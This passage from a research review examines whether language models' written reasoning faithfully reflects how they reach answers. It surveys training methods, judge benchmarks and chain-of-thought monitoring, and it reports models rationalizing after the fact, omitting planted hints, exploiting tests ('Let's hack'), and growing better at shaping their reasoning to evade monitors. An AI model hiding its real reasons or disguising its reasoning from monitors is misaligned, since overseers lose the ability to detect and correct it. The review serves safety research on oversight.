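Swaroop and colleagues built LIFT to make a model's answers depend more on its reasoning steps, whatever its initial training data.

1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for each of 1,000 questions.
2. For each step, LIFT searches about 350,000 facts and equations. It finds the group closest to the step in subject, takes the least similar fact in that group, and has the model rewrite it in the style of the original step.
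3. The model continues from the inserted fact to a new answer.
4. LIFT measures how far the log-probability of the original answer has dropped.
5. It keeps examples with a drop between 0.5 and 8. Below 0.5, the model has usually ignored the inserted fact or corrected itself.
6. The model trains on the kept examples, with more weight on larger drops. Only the text after the inserted fact counts, so the model doesn't learn to write irrelevant facts itself. If the drop was large enough, LIFT also appends the correct answer.

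In the runway tree, LIFT might replace premise 3 with "Heathrow Airport is in west London" and train on whatever the model writes next.

The table shows results before and after the arrow for a comparison model and the LIFT model. GSM8K contains school math problems, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require combining facts.

| Model and test | Drop after an inserted fact | Drop after truncation | Accuracy |
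|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 1.16 → 1.71 | 3.95 → 5.32 | 50% → 41% |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 0.07 → 0.72 | 0.21 → 0.64 | 77% → 84% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.58 → 1.33 | 3.47 → 4.66 | 90% → 87% |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 0.09 → 0.45 | 0.15 → 0.35 | 87% → 91% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.59 → 1.12 | 2.54 → 3.87 | 90% → 90% |
| Qwen3-4B, StrategyQA | 0.03 → 0.58 | 0.15 → 0.48 | 87% → 86% |

Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral's nine-point fall on GSM8K exceeds their published margins of error. Their comparison model may also exaggerate LIFT's gain, because they had fine-tuned it on answers without reasoning, which could have taught it to rely less on its steps.

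A larger drop isn't always better. In one example, Qwen3-4B was asked whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a kind of dance music, at a funeral, and was given facts about raves, dancing and funerals. Before LIFT, replacing any step of its reasoning left the answer's probability unchanged. After LIFT, replacing any step produced a drop of about 3, enough to take a nearly certain answer to about 5%. Swaroop and colleagues interpret the unchanged probability as a sign of post-hoc explanation. But the facts were still in the question, so a careful reasoner should have recovered from one irrelevant sentence.

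LIFT's faithfulness score also conflicts with accuracy. When Swaroop and colleagues gave no weight to correct answers, Qwen3-8B's faithfulness score on GSM8K rose to 3.14, but its accuracy fell to 39%. Part of this conflict may come from step 6, where LIFT attaches the correct answer to reasoning that the inserted fact has disrupted. This teaches the model to answer correctly in spite of its reasoning.

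### Training explanations to report what influenced the answer

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) trains models that write the answer before the explanation. The explanation therefore can't produce the answer, and the training aims only to make the explanation accurate.

The training adapts Siegel and colleagues' insertion test. It inserts a random word or an opinion, such as a teacher's belief about the answer, into each question. It then rewards the model if its explanation mentions an insertion that changed its answer or omits one that didn't. The score is the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation.

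| Model and insertion | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, random words | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinions | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

Training on opinions carried over to new tasks, especially in Qwen, but training on random words hardly did. Cheah and colleagues also report that training Llama on random words raised its score on opinions to 0.178, and suggest that it had learned a general rule about disclosure. However, their results table gives 0.178 for the reverse, training on opinions and testing on random words. Training on random words raised the score on opinions from 0.038 to 0.057.

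The reward checks only whether the inserted word appears in the explanation. In one question, Remy is in a hurry to give directions. Inserting "tutorially" into one option made Llama switch to another, which said that Remy would make sure the directions were accurate. The trained model explained this choice by saying that Remy would carry on "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation contradicts the chosen answer but earns the full reward.

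Cheah and colleagues also took the influence labels from the model before training, and they didn't measure how much its answers changed afterward. The trained model's reports could therefore describe what influenced its answers before training.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) examines whether training a model on one style of explanation also improves its explanations in other styles. The models classify a text, then explain the decision by naming the most important word, blanking it out, or rewriting the text so that the classification would change. The researchers build training examples by finding the word whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's own answer. An explanation counts as faithful if editing the text accordingly changes the model's answer.

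On a sentiment task, training raised Tulu-2 13B's pass rates from 14% to 26% for naming, 11% to 20% for blanking out, and 30% to 60% for rewriting. The first two had little room to rise further, since the constructed training explanations passed only 30% of the time. Training in one style also improved the others, which is partly to be expected because all three depend on finding an influential word.

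Only naming carried over reliably to explanations of several words and to new tasks, where it improved pass rates by 7.2 and 4.4 percentage points. An entailment tree also has to show how statements combine, which Doi and colleagues didn't test.

### Contextual and parametric faithfulness

Each of these methods rewards a different measure of faithfulness. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training on one measure improves the others.

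Step corruption measures *contextual faithfulness*, which is how much the answer depends on the written text. *Parametric faithfulness* is how well the text agrees with what the model has stored in its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Researchers measure parametric faithfulness by adjusting the weights so that the model "unlearns" the knowledge stated in one step, then asking the question again. If a model that has unlearned that runways are pathways for airplanes stops answering "more runways", that premise probably described knowledge the model used to answer.

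A tree can pass the parametric test even if the model wrote it after deciding, so the test comes closer to measuring whether the tree accurately describes the model's reasoning than whether the answer depends on the tree's text. It can't detect influences that the tree omits, such as the user's remark about passengers. It also doesn't suit invented worlds like Charlie's, whose facts come from the prompt rather than the weights.

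Sun and colleagues sampled several chains of thought per question and scored them on one measure. They then trained three small models either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. The table shows how many times training on one measure improved another.

| Trained on | Tested on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual measures | Parametric faithfulness | 40 of 48 |
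| Parametric faithfulness | Contextual measures, school science | 24 of 30 |
| Parametric faithfulness | Contextual measures, logic questions | 23 of 25 |
| Contextual measures | Other contextual measures, school science | 45 of 72 |
| Contextual measures | Other contextual measures, logic questions | 51 of 72 |

The evidence for transfer between contextual measures is fairly weak, because about half the cases would improve by chance if training had no effect. The gains are also small. On school science, the most effective contextual target raised the parametric score by 0.040 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training directly on that score raised it by about 0.048.

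Some measures even conflict. Training on inserted mistakes worsened results on the paraphrase test in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that the inserted-mistakes measure rewards sensitivity to changes in the text, while the paraphrase test rewards stability when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.

When several contextual measures improved together, it was mainly because the reasoning and the answer agreed better. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B chose a spa trip as a good strategy for health, but its reasoning cast doubt on the benefit. After training, its reasoning was that a spa trip involves rest and rest is healthy. This explanation is better, but the model may still have reached its answer before generating the explanation.

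### Whether the model only learns to obey edited text

A model can choose its answer early, write reasoning that leads to it, and still change the answer when someone edits that reasoning. Training on altered steps could make the model more likely to follow such edits without making its unedited reasoning a more accurate account of how it reached its answer.

Some definitions of faithfulness favor models that follow their written steps without correcting them. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), perfect step-by-step reasoning means that the answer depends only on the written step, even when that step is inconsistent with the question. A model that noticed and corrected the inconsistency would not meet this definition.

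Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *CASE* that following a chain is different from needing one. They trained models on chains that support a different answer, on questions containing misleading hints, and on questions with their text removed. They also tested a mask that blocks the model's access to the question, but not the options, while it writes the answer. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

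| Version | Answer changed by an opposing chain | Answer changed by filler dots | Truncation score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 4.2% | 0.03 | 92.2% |
| Training only | 99.4% | 7.8% | 0.04 | 94.6% |
| Mask only | 96.8% | 61.0% | 0.27 | 93.4% |
| Training and mask | 97.6% | 63.6% | 0.28 | 94.4% |

The original model nearly always followed an opposing chain of reasoning, but it rarely needed its own chain to reach its answer. Training made it follow opposing chains slightly more often and barely changed the truncation score. The questions are easy, so no training could make reasoning necessary for many of them as long as the model can see the question.

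The mask had a much larger effect, partly because a model that can't see the question and gets dots in place of the reasoning has only the options to use. The mask also can't rule out that the model chose its answer early. The model computes its activations for the reasoning text while it can still see the question, so they can carry an answer that the words don't justify. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that information from the question can travel this way.

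One of Sun and colleagues' models also learned to follow altered reasoning without becoming more dependent on having the full reasoning. Training on inserted mistakes raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on the inserted-mistake test from 0.097 to 0.191, but its truncation score went from 0.121 to 0.119. LIFT is evidence against this split, because its truncation scores rose even though it never trained on truncated reasoning. The preference training in *Breaking the Chain* can't settle whether the two effects go together, since its gains were in following edited structures.

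Planting hints in the question tests this more directly because it leaves the model's reasoning unedited. Jia and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on math problems without hints, then added wrong hints at test time. One version learned by ordinary reinforcement learning. In the other, only the words of the reasoning contributed directly to its weight updates.

Both versions followed wrong hints about equally often. With ordinary training, the hints appeared in the reasoning less often as training went on. With the modified method, the hint's value eventually appeared in about 90% of the chains that led to the hinted answer, while the rate of explicit acknowledgments held steady. This is the best evidence here that training can make unedited reasoning more revealing, although a chain can include the hint's value without acknowledging that the hint influenced the answer.

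*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for reasoning that helps a second model predict the first model's answers to altered versions of a question. The training raised a monitor's accuracy by 35 percentage points on tests with planted cues, but by only 2 points on more general changes to the question. The improvement on cues that favor an answer did not carry over to cues that argue against one.

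## What an overseer may conclude from a tree

An overseer who only wants to know whether an answer is right may not need a faithful tree. If the premises are true and every step is deductively valid, the conclusion is true, whether the model derived it from the premises or chose it first and then looked for support.

Mathematicians often believe a theorem long before they can prove it, and then search for a proof. A referee checks the steps, and would learn nothing more about the theorem by finding out that the author had guessed it years earlier. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim because of where it came from.

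A faithful tree can also be of little use to this overseer. Entailer's tree about new leaves growing in fall accurately showed how the system reached its answer, but the answer was wrong. A sound proof that "Charlie is quiet" would be better evidence for its answer, even if ProofWriter had written it after answering "True", because a program can check each line against the facts and rules.

### Where the comparison with proof breaks down

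Most trees about the real world are weaker than proofs, and the weaknesses give the origin of the tree some importance again.

A tree's steps can be valid even though nobody has checked its premises. Entailer's argument that desert plants grow closer together had a valid step and a false premise. A model that already has its answer will pick premises that support it, so the false ones are likely to be those the argument depends on. An overseer who checks a few premises at random could easily miss one of these.

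The steps in a tree may also be likely rather than certain. If each of three steps holds 90% of the time given the statements below it, all three hold only about 73% of the time.

Evidence that the tree leaves out can also undermine steps of this kind. In a deductive proof with true premises, no further fact can undo the conclusion. But the last premise of the runway tree contains the word "usually", so its conclusion can be wrong even if every sentence in the tree is true. For example, if the planes at this airport are waiting for gates, more runways may not help. A model that started from "more runways" had no reason to mention the gates, and rereading the tree won't reveal the omission, so the overseer has to look for contrary evidence elsewhere.

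Finally, the overseer may want to know why the model gave this answer, or what it will do next. Suppose a construction company has trained the airport's model to favor building work. The runway tree could still be sound and the answer correct. If the airport then asks how to shorten the lines at security, the company's training is a reason to expect the model to recommend a new terminal. The tree gives the overseer no such reason, and checking its validity would not reveal the training.

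### How much a passing tree should raise confidence

Suppose the overseer starts out 80% confident in an answer, and that a right answer's tree passes inspection 90% of the time. How much a passing tree adds then depends on how often a *wrong* answer's tree passes. If that chance is w, Bayes' rule gives

P(right | tree passes) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × w).

| Wrong answers whose trees pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
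|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| 60% | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The first row is the mathematician's case, in which no wrong answer passes inspection. A tree that passes therefore shows that the answer is right, whether the tree produced the answer or was built afterward. In the last row, right and wrong answers pass equally often, so even a tree that looks flawless is no evidence that the answer is right.

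Rationalization makes a passing tree weaker evidence by raising w, the chance that a wrong answer comes with a passing tree. When a model reasons its way to a wrong answer, an inspector may find the mistake in the tree, but a model that starts with the wrong answer can keep revising the tree until nothing looks amiss. If each attempt to support a wrong answer has a 10% chance of passing, and the model makes six independent attempts and shows only the best, the chance that at least one passes is about 47%. A passing tree then raises confidence in the answer to about 0.90 instead of 0.97, even though right answers would now almost always pass. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, so the true confidence would probably fall between those two figures.

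### Asking for a tree for the rival answer

Overseers rarely know w, but the calculation suggests they can check a tree by asking for the best possible tree for a rival answer and seeing whether that passes too.

Take the simplest case, in which exactly one of two answers is right and the two inspections are independent. The overseer is 80% confident in the first answer, and wrong answers pass 60% of the time. After the first answer's tree passes, confidence is 0.86. If the rival's tree then fails, confidence rises to

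(0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.96.

If the rival's tree also passes, confidence falls back to its starting value of 0.80. This holds for any value of w, because two passes are equally likely whichever answer is right.

The airport question shows why this is useful. Someone who accepts the runway tree would have trouble rejecting the one that leads from flight information through fewer late departures to less congestion. Together, the trees give no reason to prefer either answer, and comparing them makes it obvious that neither shows which measure would help *most*.

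The check needs a plausible rival answer, since a bad tree for an absurd answer proves little. The writer should put as much effort into the rival's tree as into the original, but a model may not do this for an answer it has just rejected. A separate model could write both trees, and the inspector shouldn't know which answer the first model chose.

Kim and colleagues ran a similar check in formal logic, asking GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to prove both a statement and its opposite. The models rarely managed both, but formal proof checking is strict, and more rival trees should pass in school science, where the steps are looser. An overseer can measure this by requesting trees for known wrong answers and counting how many pass, which directly estimates w.

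A rival tree that passes shows only that the overseer can't tell the two answers apart by inspecting their trees. It doesn't show that the original was a rationalization, because a model that reasoned carefully from pathways to runways could still argue for flight information on request.

### How well judges detect rationalization from the text

Everything above assumes a competent inspector. Two benchmarks test language models in this role, both on chains of thought.

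For *FaithCoT-Bench*, two experts labeled more than 1,000 chains from four models as faithful or unfaithful. The questions covered logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. The researchers compared 11 automatic methods with the experts' labels using the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the unfaithful chains and wrongly flags few faithful ones. The best method overall, a language model that judged each chain as a whole, scored between 41.6 and 79.2 out of 100. The table averages its scores over the four subjects.

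| Model that wrote the chains | Random guessing | Step corruption (inserted mistakes) | Judge reading the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 57 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40 | 47 | 71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26 | 35 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 | 40 | 47 |

The researchers conclude that stronger models write more deceptively plausible chains, which makes unfaithfulness harder to detect. But some of the decline in the judge's F1 score occurs because the experts labeled fewer of the stronger models' chains unfaithful, which lowers the F1 score of any method, including guessing. The judge beat guessing by more than 30 points for each of the first three models and by 24 for Gemini, so only the Gemini result suggests that the judge got worse at detecting unfaithful chains.

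The labels are a bigger problem because the experts could only look for signs in the text, such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. Their final agreement was high, but the judge's score measures only how often it agrees with two experts who read the same text. A smooth rationalization with no skipped steps could fool the judge and both experts. The judge may also have beaten step corruption partly because it used the same evidence as the experts, while step corruption measures how the answer behaves. On Gemini's biology chains, however, removing steps beat the judge, 66.7 to 42.5.

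The same data give a rough idea of w in practice. The experts called the chain faithful for 605 of 790 right answers (77%) and for 189 of 393 wrong ones (48%). At these rates, a favorable verdict would raise an overseer's confidence from 0.80 to 0.86, as it did with the lenient inspector above. The experts were judging faithfulness, so an inspector looking for errors in the argument should do better.

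In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested whether judges can find such errors. They started with 450 math solutions in which people had approved every step. They then had a language model replace one step in each with a plausible version that didn't follow. In the first test, the judge saw the suspect step and the steps before it. In the second, it saw the whole solution and had to find the error.

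| Judge | Bad step caught | Good step wrongly flagged | Bad solution flagged | Good solution wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

Judges were much more reliable on single steps than on whole solutions. When given whole solutions, they flagged 40% to 55% of the flawless ones and identified the exact bad step only 56% to 68% of the time. If one solution in ten contained an error, about four in five of o4-mini's flags on whole solutions would be false alarms. Entailment trees make it easy to submit steps one at a time because they show which sentences support each conclusion.

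The judges were worse at detecting gaps. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution and asked the judges to score its completeness from 0 to 4. Even with 70% of the steps deleted, the average score stayed around 3. The reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which was also one of the judges, so the size of the error is uncertain. But a judge that misses deleted steps in a calculation is unlikely to detect missing evidence about airport gates, because its absence would leave no visible gap.

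*C²-Faith* uses "causality" to mean that each step follows from the ones before it, which this report calls validity. A valid rationalization should therefore pass its causality check. Neither benchmark compares a judge's verdict with the known origin of the reasoning, as an experimenter can do after planting a hint.

### Whether to trust reasoning that the model needed

Some researchers think overseers can still learn a lot from stated reasoning, at least when the model can't do the task without it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends that developers use automated monitors to read models' chains of thought and flag signs of misbehavior. For example, models often write something like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Such a monitor can be useful even if the chain leaves out some of the model's reasoning.

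Their main argument concerns the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models.

1. While a transformer computes one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones.
2. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many dependent steps the model can carry out before it writes something.
3. To use a late layer's result as the starting point for more computation, the model has to write a token and read it back.
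4. A task that needs a long enough sequence of dependent steps therefore forces some of the reasoning into the text.

Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually understand this text, because models learn from human writing. Their second, weaker reason for optimism is that models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes the same argument, citing earlier experiments in which difficult tasks made the chain a necessary part of the computation. Its claim that this forces models to "reveal their reasoning" is slightly too strong. Korbak and colleagues say more carefully that some of the reasoning must appear, but that the incriminating part could stay hidden while the visible part looks harmless.

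The necessity argument gives little support to trees for easy science questions, which models can often answer without writing out any reasoning first. It applies better to long derivations in invented worlds. An overseer can find out which case applies by asking the model the same questions without a tree.

Where the tree appears also matters. A tree in a reasoning model's reply may only present work the model already did in its chain of thought, and developers reward replies for pleasing people. Korbak and colleagues trust the chain of thought more because developers typically reward only the result it leads to. An overseer who can read both the tree and the chain should compare them.

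Monitoring works to some extent. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read the chain outperformed those that saw only the model's actions, and longer chains were typically easier to monitor. This fits the necessity argument, although a long chain can still omit a planted hint.

Critics reply that even if explanations are useful on average, any one of them may be unreliable. Anthropic wrote in 2025, when it published its planted-hint results, that there is no specific reason why stated reasoning must reflect the true process. Training can also make that reasoning less reliable as evidence. Redwood Research warns in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that after such accidents, a misleading chain of thought could lead observers to mistake deliberate misbehavior for an honest error. It also notes that Anthropic doesn't rely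 much on chain-of-thought monitoring for the claims in its risk report.

### What laboratories said in 2026

OpenAI has relied heavily on monitoring chains of thought, and its public statements expressed more worry over the year. In March, its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented the models' lack of control as reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning will have trouble hiding anything in it.

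By September, the company's chief scientist was less confident. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls such monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" but writes that the ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, and they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also do much more without writing out their reasoning, which directly weakens the argument from necessity.

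OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better basic training and some architecture changes improve what models can do without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase their control over the chain. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they scale. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) similarly argues that as perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) falls, models do more work without writing it down.

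The British government's AI Security Institute has seen the same trend in its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

OpenAI suggests in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the risk of a model evading its monitors may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, which would give the necessity argument some support.

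Training may also be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for writing chains that are informative about its output. This improved monitoring in all three models they tested whose chains had become less monitorable, for instance because training had compressed them. The reward is based on mutual information, which is symmetric, so a chain that produces the answer and a chain written to fit the answer can score equally well. More relevant here, they report that in models with undamaged chains, the training also made the final answer depend more on the chain.

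If these trends continue, more trees will come from models that didn't need them to reach their answers. An overseer who only wants a correct answer loses little, because they can still check the premises and steps. An overseer who wants to know the model's reasons will have to rely more on experiments, or on systems designed to compute the answer from the tree.

| Purpose of the tree | Property needed | Test that bears on it |
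|---|---|---|
| To decide whether the answer is right | True premises and valid steps, with no important contrary evidence left out | Check premises against outside sources and steps one at a time; inspect a tree for a rival answer |
| To teach someone the subject | True premises, and valid steps that people can follow | Check the premises and steps; ask readers what they understood |
| To correct the answer by correcting the tree | An answer that depends on the tree | Edit a premise so that the tree implies a specific new answer |
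| To learn why the model gave the answer | A faithful tree that leaves out no major influence | Plant a hint or change a fact, and see whether the tree reports it when the answer changes |
| To predict the model's next answer | A faithful tree whose reasons also apply to new cases | Have an observer who knows the first answer predict related ones, with and without the tree |
| To catch a hidden aim | Written reasoning that the task requires and that training hasn't taught the model to disguise | Try the task without written reasoning; test monitors on planted misbehavior |
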